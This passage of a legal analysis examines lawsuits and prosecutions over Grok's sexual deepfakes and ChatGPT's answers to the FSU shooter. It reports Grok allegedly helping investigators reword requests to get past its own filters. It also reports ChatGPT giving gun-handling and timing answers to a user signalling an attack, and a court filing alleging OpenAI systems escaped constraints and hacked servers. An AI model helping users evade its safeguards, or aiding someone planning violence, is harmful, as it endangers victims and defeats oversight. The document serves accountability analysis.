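In its letter, California told xAI to stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM. The same month, 35 attorneys general from other states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to the company. They wanted it to remove the existing images, act against the users responsible and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia.

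Ten months later, two of the signatories, Virginia's Jay Jones and Oregon's Dan Rayfield, sued SpaceX, xAI's new owner, under consumer protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes their suits as the first by states against the company.

The most detailed account here of the complaints is Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a Wired article. The states quote internal safety instructions that told Grok to "assume good faith" and noted that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor. The second point is literally true, since some teenagers are 18 or 19. But a company that wanted to avoid making CSAM would have told the model to refuse when in doubt, whereas these instructions encouraged it to comply.

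The instructions are weaker evidence than Alien Chat's prompt, though they suggest that someone at xAI considered requests involving teenagers and chose a permissive rule. That might satisfy a German court, but an American prosecutor would have trouble arguing that it shows a purpose to help offenders.

The states also say that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete CSAM reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which could not act on 90 per cent of them. Michigan Public (2026) describes a similar allegation in a class action over sexual images of real people. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images. If the 90 per cent figure is right, xAI's reporting was nearly useless for protecting children. That would not necessarily be a crime, because federal law requires companies to report apparent CSAM but leaves most of the details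 in a report to their discretion.

SpaceX answered that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). Some users no doubt did, but Bouchaud documented Grok carrying out plain requests to put a teenager in a "tiny black bikini", and worse. Virginia's investigators say that when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued, it identified the words that set off its filters, helped them rewrite their requests and then carried them out. If so, SpaceX has little basis for blaming users who got around the safeguards.

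Consumer law also lets the states bring a claim over what the company itself said. They argue that their tests contradict assurances a SpaceX official gave New York's city council in October. Section 230 is no defence to a claim that a company misdescribed its product, and the states do not have to prove that anyone at SpaceX meant to help a user commit a crime.

### Criminal complaints outside France

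**Spain** came closest to what France did. In February 2026 the government asked the public prosecution service to examine whether X, Meta and TikTok were committing crimes through AI-generated CSAM. The request named the companies rather than their users, which is possible because Spanish law covers realistic images of minors and lets courts convict companies of these offences. The government can only ask, and the prosecutor general decides whether to act after consulting the country's senior prosecutors.

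In spring 2026 the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, complained to prosecutors of defamation and insult over text that Grok produced after an X user prompted it to abuse her. She directed the complaint against persons unknown, which left open whether the user alone was responsible. The user is easier to prosecute, having asked for the abuse, but the company might also be liable. Under Swiss law, a court can fine a business if someone commits an offence within it and poor organisation makes it impossible to identify who. That rule could apply to a product that nobody supervises closely, but prosecutors would still have to argue that the offence took place within xAI and was not the user's alone.

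In January 2026 the head of the Irish police's cybercrime bureau told a parliamentary committee that officers were investigating about 200 reports of illegal images involving Grok. Investigations of individual images lead first to the users who asked for them, but they could also lead to X if officers found that the company had known about particular images and left them up.

In **Brazil**, a member of Congress took the matter to prosecutors and the data protection authority, according to Zeale. Federal prosecutors then joined two regulators in sending recommendations to X. Brazilian prosecutors can bring civil actions on the public's behalf, so their involvement does not make a case criminal. **India's** technology ministry ordered X to remove obscene material and report on its compliance. The order carried the threat that X could lose its legal protection for users' posts, which would expose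 the company to prosecution.

In **Britain**, creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult became an offence on 6 February 2026, just after the Grok images appeared, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). For the January images of adults, police could generally pursue only people who had shared or threatened to share them. Generated CSAM was already illegal.

### Why the criminal case came from Paris

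Prosecutors need a suitable offence, but most of these countries had one. According to Recording Law's *Teens Sue xAI Over Grok's Sexually Explicit Deepfake Images*, 45 American states had made AI-generated CSAM a crime by mid-2025. Virginia has also punished the malicious sharing of sexual deepfakes since 2019, yet its attorney general sued under consumer law. France's 2024 offence of sharing sexual deepfakes did fit unusually well.

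The presence of a local office also explains little. The gendarmes could search X's Paris office, but X's main European company is based in Dublin, where the police have a cybercrime bureau and the law on CSAM covers computer-generated images. If an office, a specialised police unit and a relevant offence were enough to prompt a criminal investigation, Ireland should have been the first to investigate the company.

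A duty to act on complaints would make a criminal case more likely in Germany than in France. German prosecutors must investigate when they have enough initial suspicion, whereas French prosecutors may decide not to pursue a case. French officials must report crimes they discover in their work, and both ministers and deputies reported the Grok images. Those reports put pressure on the Paris prosecutors but did not oblige them to pursue the company.

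A slow regulator cannot explain why France differed from its neighbours. The European Commission supervises X for the whole European Union, so Ireland, Germany and Spain were waiting for the same regulator. The Paris prosecutors also took up the images on 2 January, more than three weeks before the Commission opened its case. In Britain, Ofcom has been slow too, but no criminal case against X or xAI over the images is publicly known. Regulatory speed does help explain the response in Indonesia and Malaysia, which could block Grok within days and had less need of prosecutors.

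Two other features of the French case explain more. The Paris prosecutors had been investigating X for a year, so they could add the images to an existing file without a new decision to investigate the company. French prosecutors also direct the police during an investigation, whereas in Ireland and England the police investigate and prosecutors mostly decide later whether to bring charges. Police who receive 200 reports about 200 images will tend to open cases about images, while a prosecutor with a file on the company will ask what its managers knew. The Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section had already used this approach against Telegram.

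American prosecutors can direct investigations as well, and they can reach xAI's staff and records. But they generally have to prove that a developer's purpose was to help offenders, and state prosecutors also face Section 230. The Justice Department refused even to help the French. Under a California law in force since January, local prosecutors can instead seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation from companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of deepfakes, a much easier standard to meet than the criminal one.

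Money is also a factor. Jones says his office lacks resources, and the two states hired a private law firm led by Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. A state can hand much of a civil suit to outside lawyers, which it can rarely do with a prosecution.

Spain is the hardest country to classify because its government, not its prosecutors or police, pushed for an investigation. This suggests that political will can get a case started even when no investigation is already open. France is the only country here whose prosecutors have pursued the company this far, so any explanation based on it is tentative.

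### When both a regulator and a prosecutor have a case

A regulator can give prosecutors much of the information they lack. Companies must answer Ofcom accurately and on time or face a fine, and the Commission can also demand documents. X's own risk reports may be useful to both sides in Paris. An assessment that CSAM was a low risk supports a manager who says the images came as a surprise, but prosecutors could ask why X gave Grok an image editor without assessing the editor's risks. The American suits could also help, because documents that the states obtain and file in open court would be available to the French judges.

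In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had relied on statements that the law required the defendant to give to government inspectors. The ruling gives prosecutors a reason to avoid building a case on answers that a regulator compelled managers to give, though it does not protect documents that already existed, such as internal emails.

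A criminal case can also make the regulator's work harder. Executives who might face prison have good reason to say as little as possible, even about how to fix the product. The Commission has no automatic access to the confidential French file. A regulator may also wait for the criminal court, or prosecutors may wait for the regulator, and years may pass without either acting.

Regulatory fines can also conflict with criminal prosecutions. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. This can apply to a regulator's fine because the EU's Court of Justice considers how punitive a penalty is, not only whether the law calls it criminal. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, so X would have a strong argument that Article 50 covers them.

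France has already lost a prosecution in a similar way. In 2015 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that people could not face both the financial markets regulator and a criminal court for the same insider trading. The ruling ended a trial over shares in EADS, now Airbus.

The European rule is less absolute and applies only if the first decision is final and the second case concerns the same person and the same facts. Even then, the Court of Justice allowed exceptions in *bpost* (2022), which concerned a Belgian postal company that two regulators had fined. Two sets of proceedings are acceptable if clear rules make them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, the cases run close together in time and the combined penalty is not excessive. The Commission and the Paris judges therefore have reason to coordinate. They could also argue that the facts differ, since the Commission is examining how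 X managed risks and the judges are examining particular crimes.

The investigations may also concern different companies. Ofcom and both data regulators are investigating the Dublin-based X Internet Unlimited Company, which is not among the three companies the Paris prosecutors named. The British investigation of xAI does overlap with the French one, but Article 50 covers only decisions made within the EU.

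Musk and Yaccarino would gain least from the rule. In *Orsi and Baldetti* (2017), the Court of Justice allowed Italy to prosecute two managers over unpaid tax after it had penalised their companies for the same debts. A fine on X would therefore not stop the French judges from sending either of them to trial.

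## The Florida investigation of OpenAI, from April 2026

American prosecutors left the Grok images to civil lawyers, but in April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over written answers that ChatGPT gave a student before a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to determine whether the company is criminally responsible for those answers. Caputo (2026), in *Uthmeier expands criminal AI investigation to USF murders*, calls the investigation the first attempt in the United States to hold AI executives or programmers criminally accountable for what generative software does.

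### What the chat logs show

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee and wounded five or six other people (accounts differ). Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors want the death penalty. The case against him also remains unproven. His trial will not begin until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026).

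The local prosecutor's office gave the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the earliest from March 2024. The site's review, which Orlando Weekly republished, found that Ikner asked almost daily about homework, clothes, his weight and relationships. He also mentioned suicide repeatedly, and at least three times he brought up Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. On the night before the shooting he wrote that God had given up on him, but the messages from the next morning matter most to the investigation.

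| Time on 17 April | Ikner's question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:27 | How many victims it takes to get into the media | Three or more dead is often the unofficial bar for national coverage, though fewer can be enough |
| Shortly afterwards | "what about 3 plus at fsu" | National coverage would be almost certain |
| About 10:00 | How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | A campus lockdown, national media, condolences from the president |
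| During the morning | How to fire a shotgun and a Glock pistol; when the student union is busiest | Instructions for both guns; between 11:30 and 1:30 |
| 11:54 | How to take the safety off a shotgun | Detailed instructions |

The first shot came at 11:57. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that Ikner also asked whether school shooters end up in maximum-security prisons.

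WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* notes that the answers appear factual. None of the answers in these accounts approves of a shooting or urges Ikner to carry one out. In the most uncomfortable one, about ammunition, ChatGPT asked what he was planning to use it for and offered to recommend a suitable gun. A shop assistant might say the same to any customer, but Ikner had also been asking how much news coverage a shooting at his own university would get.

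OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* that ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything harmful. That is a fair description of each answer taken alone, but it leaves out that ChatGPT received all the questions from one person within a few hours. OpenAI also says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and told the police. It did not answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system works or when it contacted the police.

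Some of the public allegations go further than the messages. In its civil suit against the company, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) says that Ikner asked how many people he would need to kill "to become notorious", which is a lawyer's paraphrase of his question about media coverage. It also says that ChatGPT explained the Glock minutes before the attack, but his last question, at 11:54, was about the shotgun. This matters because the complaint says the Glock killed both men. For several of ChatGPT's answers, the state cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow, not the logs. The Post Millennial's headline, *ChatGPT told FSU shooter to target children to draw more attention*, is even less accurate. ChatGPT had said that a shooting with fewer victims can make national news if it happens at an elementary school or a major college, which is not an instruction to attack children.

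### The inquiry becomes criminal

Uthmeier announced his first inquiry on 9 April 2026, soon after the messages became public. The inquiry also covered child sexual abuse material, the encouragement of suicide and risks to national security. *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (Caputo, 2026) reports that his office would not say whether the inquiry was civil or criminal. eWEEK's *Florida AG's OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* cites a Bloomberg Law report that the state's data privacy unit was handling the inquiry, which suggested that Florida was using its consumer-protection powers.

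On 21 April Uthmeier announced a separate criminal investigation by the Office of Statewide Prosecution, after prosecutors had made an initial review of the logs. The civil inquiry continued alongside it. The Florida Attorney General's Office published a list of what the prosecutors had subpoenaed from OpenAI:

- All policies and internal training materials, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, on users' threats to harm others, on users' threats to harm themselves, and on cooperating with the police, including the reporting of past, present or possible future crimes. If a policy changed, OpenAI must supply every version and the dates of the changes.
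- An organisational chart of executives, directors, department heads and senior managers, and a list of all employees working on ChatGPT with their titles or roles, as of 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025.
- Everything OpenAI has released publicly about the shooting, including press releases and interviews.

The starting date matches Ikner's earliest messages, from March 2024. The request for policies runs until a year after the shooting, so prosecutors can also see whether OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. The list is narrower than the publicity suggested. It covers the company's rules and the names of its staff, but not internal emails, safety test results or any record of what OpenAI's systems did with Ikner's account. Prosecutors often begin this way because they need to know who was in charge before deciding whose messages to demand.

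**The University of South Florida killings.** On 27 April Uthmeier extended the investigation to the deaths of Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, two doctoral students at the University of South Florida (USF) in Tampa. Prosecutors there have charged Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, with murdering them. Axios' *Florida AG probes ChatGPT's role in USF student killings* (2026) reports from court records that, three days before the students disappeared, Abugharbieh allegedly asked ChatGPT what happens if someone is put in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. He allegedly also asked about guns, vehicle identification numbers, and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot.

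Florida alleges in its civil complaint that ChatGPT "advised" Abugharbieh on how to dispose of bodies. Axios and Caputo quote his questions but none of the replies, so their accounts don't show whether ChatGPT refused or gave instructions. He allegedly asked about a new owner of an iPhone on 19 April, three days after anyone last heard from the students, and later asked what "missing endangered adult" meant. These questions are of limited use to the state because ChatGPT's replies could not have helped with a killing that had already happened. At the time of the extension, Uthmeier's office was still considering whether to subpoena OpenAI over this case.

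As far as is publicly known, no charge had followed either killing by early December 2026, and Florida had not closed the investigation. In late September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, mentioned it only as an inquiry into possible charges. Prosecutors would need a grand jury to charge anyone with first-degree murder, because Florida's constitution requires an indictment for a capital crime. No grand jury step is public, but grand juries meet in secret, so one may have convened without the public knowing.

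### The three elements of helping with a crime

Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes treats a person who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime as a principal in the first degree, as guilty as the person who commits it. The rule applies if the main offender commits or attempts the crime, even if the helper is not present.

The first element is therefore a completed or attempted crime. Two people died at FSU, and Ikner is being prosecuted for murdering them. The state can charge a helper before Ikner is convicted, but it would have to prove the murder again at the helper's trial. This is unlikely to be hard, though prosecutors may well prefer to wait for Ikner's trial. State Attorney Jack Campbell, who is prosecuting Ikner, told WPTV that he would not comment on the ChatGPT evidence until the case is in court, but said such records often reveal what a suspect was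 thinking. His office can use the messages to prove that Ikner planned the killings, and it gains nothing from a public argument that somebody else shares the blame.

The second element is an act that assisted or encouraged the crime. The help need not have been essential. Telling someone when a building is busiest assists him if he uses the answer to time an attack, and the shooting began within the hours ChatGPT had named. Ikner, an FSU student, might already have known when the union was busy, but that would only make the help less important. The shotgun answer came closest to the attack, but if the Glock killed both victims, that answer would be better evidence of assisting the attempted murders, or the attack as a whole, than the two killings.

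The third element is intent. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have meant the help to assist the crime. In *Staten v. State* (1988), the Florida Supreme Court applied this rule to the getaway driver in a robbery. A driver who knows the plan and waits to help the robbers escape is a principal, because intent can naturally be inferred from the waiting. Florida courts have repeatedly held that merely knowing about a crime is not enough.

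### Would a person have faced a murder charge?

Uthmeier's best-known statement about the case is that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He was more specific at his press conference, where he said that, in his prosecutors' view, the bot would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The claim depends on what the imagined person knew.

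Suppose Ikner had put each of his questions to a different person. A journalism lecturer explains which shootings make the national news, a fellow student tells him when the union is crowded, and a gun-shop employee shows him the safety catch. Although all three have helped him, none is guilty of anything and prosecutors would not consider charging them, because none of them meant anyone to die.

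If one friend had received all the questions by text message and taken them for morbid curiosity, the friend may have been foolish but would still not be an accomplice to murder, because an accomplice has to want the murder to happen. If the friend realised what Ikner was planning and still explained the safety catch at 11:54, a murder charge would be quite likely. A jury could reasonably infer that someone who knowingly gives that help at that moment intends the result. *People v. Lauria*, the California case about the telephone answering service, supports the inference, because the court suggested that knowledge alone might prove intent if the crime were serious.

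Uthmeier's statement is therefore right only about a friend who understood the plan. Nothing in the published messages shows that ChatGPT had anything like that understanding. Lawyers for Chabba's family also make this point, arguing in the passage The Post Millennial quotes that the conversations would have alarmed "any thinking human", but that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or that its makers never designed it to. This is a good argument that the product was defective, but in a criminal trial it would help the defence, because someone who helps without recognising the danger is not an accomplice.

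A company is further from guilt than the friend who missed the signs, since the friend at least read the messages.

| Element | A friend who misses the plan | A friend who understands it | OpenAI, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murder or an attempt | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| An act that helped | Yes | Yes | Probably, if ChatGPT's answers count as the company's act |
| Intent that the crime happen | No | A jury could infer it | None known |

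For the second element, Florida would have to treat the answers as OpenAI's own, which it must also do to get past Section 230. This is probably the easier part, because Ikner typed only the questions. The third element requires a human being, and no public evidence suggests that any employee read the messages before the shooting. OpenAI says it identified the account afterward. Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew about a reporting rule. That approach can help prove knowledge but works badly for intent, because combining harmless facts known to different employees does not show that any of them wanted a murder.

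Uthmeier acknowledged to reporters that the case was "uncharted territory" and that he was not certain OpenAI had any criminal liability. He said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should be held accountable if they knew such events might happen and carried on for profit. That describes recklessness, or even negligence, which is a coherent reason to punish someone but is not Florida's test for a principal.

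### What the US Supreme Court requires of a helper

Two recent Supreme Court rulings support the same conclusion. Both came in civil suits and concern federal law, so they do not bind a Florida court applying Florida's statute. But the justices drew on the general criminal law of aiding and abetting, and a defence lawyer would cite the rulings prominently.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group used their services, and their algorithms had recommended its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack so as to help it succeed, and found that they had mostly stood back while their general services ran as usual.

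Florida's facts are stronger in one respect, because ChatGPT gave Ikner answers he could use that day, whereas the relatives in *Taamneh* did not claim that the gunman had used the platforms at all. The court said that a closer link between the help and the crime can make up for weaker evidence of a guilty mind, and vice versa. It also left room for liability when a company supplies something unusually dangerous. But a closer link cannot make up for the complete absence of a guilty mind, and ChatGPT answered Ikner as it answered everyone.

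*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the theory that OpenAI knew of a general danger and put profit first. Mexico accused American gun companies of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the companies had helped break the law. It alleged that they knew some dealers were selling guns illegally, kept supplying them through wholesalers, declined to impose controls and designed guns that appealed to the cartels.

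The court was again unanimous. It accepted that the manufacturers might well know that some dealers sold illegally, but held that this was at most indifference. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had helped with, and failing to police customers does not usually count as participating in their crimes.

Florida avoids the first of these weaknesses because it can identify the crime, the user and the answers. The second is much harder to avoid. Uthmeier describes a company that knew the danger and "still turned to profit", which is very close to the complaint that the Supreme Court threw out, with violent users in place of rogue dealers and missing filters in place of missing controls. If such allegations do not amount to aiding and abetting in a civil suit, they are unlikely to do so in a murder trial.

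### A charge that does not need intent

Prosecutors could avoid the problem by charging manslaughter. Florida punishes a killing by "culpable negligence" with up to 15 years in prison. Jurors may convict if the defendant consciously followed a course of conduct that they must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, but the defendant need not have intended to kill anyone.

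The state's civil lawyers have already drafted something similar. Their gross negligence count accuses OpenAI and Altman of "conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of others. It alleges that OpenAI ignored its own scientists and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. To turn this into manslaughter, prosecutors would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt and also show that the harm was "likely". That could be difficult, because eWEEK cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly users and very few of them kill anyone, so a killing could be foreseeable without being likely.

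Causation is another obstacle, since Ikner's own decision to shoot came between the answers and the deaths. Courts sometimes hold a defendant responsible despite another person's decision if that decision was foreseeable. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son killed four pupils at his school. They had given him access to the gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them his violent drawings. The Crumbleys had a warning about one boy, a legal duty to control him and an obvious way to intervene. A prosecutor would want to show that OpenAI had a comparable warning about one user, or at least about one kind of conversation that its filters kept missing.

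Lawyers disagree about how much of a warning is enough. Those who have sued for the FSU victims think the conversation itself was sufficient, because a properly designed product would have detected the warning in it. OpenAI's lawyers answer that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Just Security's guide emphasises repeated and credible warnings, which places it between these two positions. The Daily Journal expects developers to rely on *Lauria* to argue that knowledge is not intent. That is a good defence against a charge of aiding murder but a much weaker one against manslaughter, where intent is not an element.

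Based on what is public so far, a manslaughter charge would fit Uthmeier's description of the case better than a murder charge. It would still be difficult to prosecute, mainly because causation would be hard to prove.

### Evidence that would change the analysis

The policies that Florida has subpoenaed could help prosecutors show carelessness, but neither they nor the staff lists would show that anybody intended a shooting. It would be evidence of carelessness if OpenAI's rules told staff to review conversations in which a user combined suicidal statements with questions about guns and a named place, and nobody did so. If the company had no such rule, prosecutors would ask who had decided against one, and the staff lists would help them find that person.

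Records about Ikner's account would matter more, but the published list does not include them. OpenAI's automated systems may have flagged his messages before 17 April. If they did and no human looked, the company failed to act on a warning. If an employee read "what about 3 plus at fsu" that morning and left the account running, prosecutors could point to a person who knew about the message, and a manslaughter case would become realistic. The state would still need to show a legal duty to act, because failing to intervene is an omission.

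For the murder theory, prosecutors would need something like the instructions in the Alien Chat case, such as a message in which a manager told engineers to let ChatGPT help with violent plans because refusals drove users away. No such message is public. One would show a deliberate choice to help users plan violence, though a defence lawyer could still argue that the manager wanted to keep customers and did not intend anyone to die.

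The warnings Florida has made public are more general. In its complaint, the state quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". The state concludes that OpenAI has known for years that ChatGPT advises criminals. The quotation shows that OpenAI knew the model could produce this type of output. But OpenAI disclosed the limitation publicly and said it was working to reduce it, which makes the company look less guilty than if it had hidden the risk.

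The allegations about GPT-4o are more serious. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch to the day before, and compressed months of safety testing into one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff personally when they asked for more time. An employee later complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If this is true, a prosecutor would have the named individual, decision and motive needed to show recklessness.

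The complaint does not show a link to the shooting, however. It lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", and Ikner is not among them. It also does not explain why more testing would have caught a conversation made up mostly of ordinary questions. Prosecutors would need to show which model answered him, what OpenAI's tests had found about similar conversations, and whether a safeguard the company rejected would have stopped the answers.

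A Canadian case involved a more specific warning. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account months earlier, and that alarmed employees had considered telling the police before the company decided not to. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, but Van Rootselaar opened another. The Canadian facts are much closer to recklessness than the public facts from FSU because people at OpenAI knew about a particular user and decided how to respond.

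The ban came two months after the FSU shooting, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI knew when Ikner was using ChatGPT. It is more relevant to the USF killings of April 2026. By then the company had dealt with Ikner's account, had seen the Canadian warning come true and was reconsidering when to alert the police. If ChatGPT did give Abugharbieh useful advice before the killings, Florida could argue that OpenAI had been warned twice. The extension of the investigation to the USF killings attracted less attention, but it may give prosecutors a stronger case on what the company knew, although they have published much less about ChatGPT's answers.

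### The move to civil law

On 1 June 2026, less than six weeks after announcing the criminal investigation, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten claims, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The complaint says that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of the claims is for aiding and abetting. Most of the complaint is about other subjects, including children's data, addiction, unreliable advice and Altman's reputation for honesty.

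A civil suit avoids nearly every obstacle in the criminal case. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, which treats a company as acting wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state can rely on what OpenAI told the public, including its assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, without having to find an employee who wanted a crime to happen. It needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. The suit also names Altman personally and alleges that he chose which features went into production, though a criminal charge against him would require far more than that.

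The suit spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Also in September, Uthmeier proposed a new offence for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he doubts existing law is enough.

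On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing new models without guardrails from an independent third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*; Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The state's argument had moved far from the FSU logs. It cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints, hacked into other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Uthmeier says the company has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

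A Florida judge can plausibly order a company to change how it serves children in Florida, but it would be extraordinary for the same judge to halt the development of models that OpenAI builds in California for users worldwide. The hacking incidents also have little to do with the consumer claims in the June suit. There is no public sign that the court has granted either half of the request.

Other states have used only civil law. The multistate subpoena of June arrived days after OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing, and the company promised to respond "constructively" (Condon). On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous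 medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states can thus cite violence as evidence that OpenAI misdescribed its product, without having to argue that the company was an accomplice. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

OpenAI also faces civil suits over the FSU shooting. Chabba's widow sued in federal court in May, and a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of these suits. It argues that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

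If the federal judge rules that OpenAI owed the victims no duty, prosecutors would find it very hard to build a manslaughter case on the company's failure to act. If the suits go forward, the families' lawyers can demand the internal messages and account records that Florida's published subpoena did not request, and prosecutors could use whatever becomes public.

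## Disputes over due process, free speech and foreign evidence, 2025 and 2026

X has called the Paris investigation unfair since July 2025, before any court could weigh the evidence. OpenAI has mostly argued about what ChatGPT told the FSU gunman, but it could raise several of the same objections if Florida charges it. A few of these objections could end a case, while others would at most exclude a document or delay a trial.

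### Fair notice

People should be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they act. A developer can argue that nobody reading the laws on murder, obscenity or computer sabotage would have learned that they could be guilty of a crime because of a statistical system's output. Prosecutors have given this argument some support. The Shanghai authorities changed the offence in the Alien Chat case at almost every stage, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called his case "uncharted territory" before proposing a new offence for companies like OpenAI.

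Courts do not require a statute to mention the technology involved. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), the US Supreme Court asked whether the law had made it reasonably clear that the conduct was criminal, and did not require an earlier case with similar facts. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Cantoni v. France* (1996). It upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that only pharmacists could sell, although French courts had disagreed about which products counted as medicines. It reasoned that people who run a business can be expected to take legal advice about its risks. Under that reasoning, a company with a large legal department will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee prosecution.

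Courts object when a judge expands an old offence to cover conduct that has already happened. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed the trespass convictions of two Black students who had sat down at a lunch counter in South Carolina. The statute prohibited entering after a warning, but the state's courts had extended it to people who refused to leave.

The strength of a developer's fair-notice objection depends largely on intent. Someone who means to help a murderer cannot object that the law on accomplices doesn't mention chatbots. If Florida proved the intent that its law requires, the objection would mostly disappear. If a court instead convicted OpenAI as an accomplice because the company "should have done" something, the court would be rewriting the offence, and OpenAI would have a strong ground of appeal under *Bouie*.

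The Paris offences differ greatly in how foreseeable their use was. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) lists one that expressly covers sexual content generated by an algorithm, and that offence had existed for 19 months when Grok began generating images of strangers undressed. The first offence that the office announced in July 2025, distorting a data processing system, dates from a 1988 law against hacking. French judges must interpret criminal statutes strictly, so X has a good argument that a company could not have foreseen the use of this law against changes to its own recommendation software.

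The Alien Chat defendants' complaint is weaker than the changing charges make it seem. They launched the app in June 2023, two months before the regulation that made them responsible as producers took effect. But they kept it running until April 2024, and selling obscene material had been a crime in China for decades.

### Demands for code, data and documents

In July 2025 the French authorities asked X for access to its recommendation algorithm and for real-time data about all user posts, according to Hendrix. X refused, saying it was defending its users' data and its right to due process. It also objected to David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, the experts it expected to examine the material. Chavalarias, a mathematician, had launched a campaign to help people leave X, and Panahi had worked with him. Panahi denied any involvement and said X had named him by mistake.

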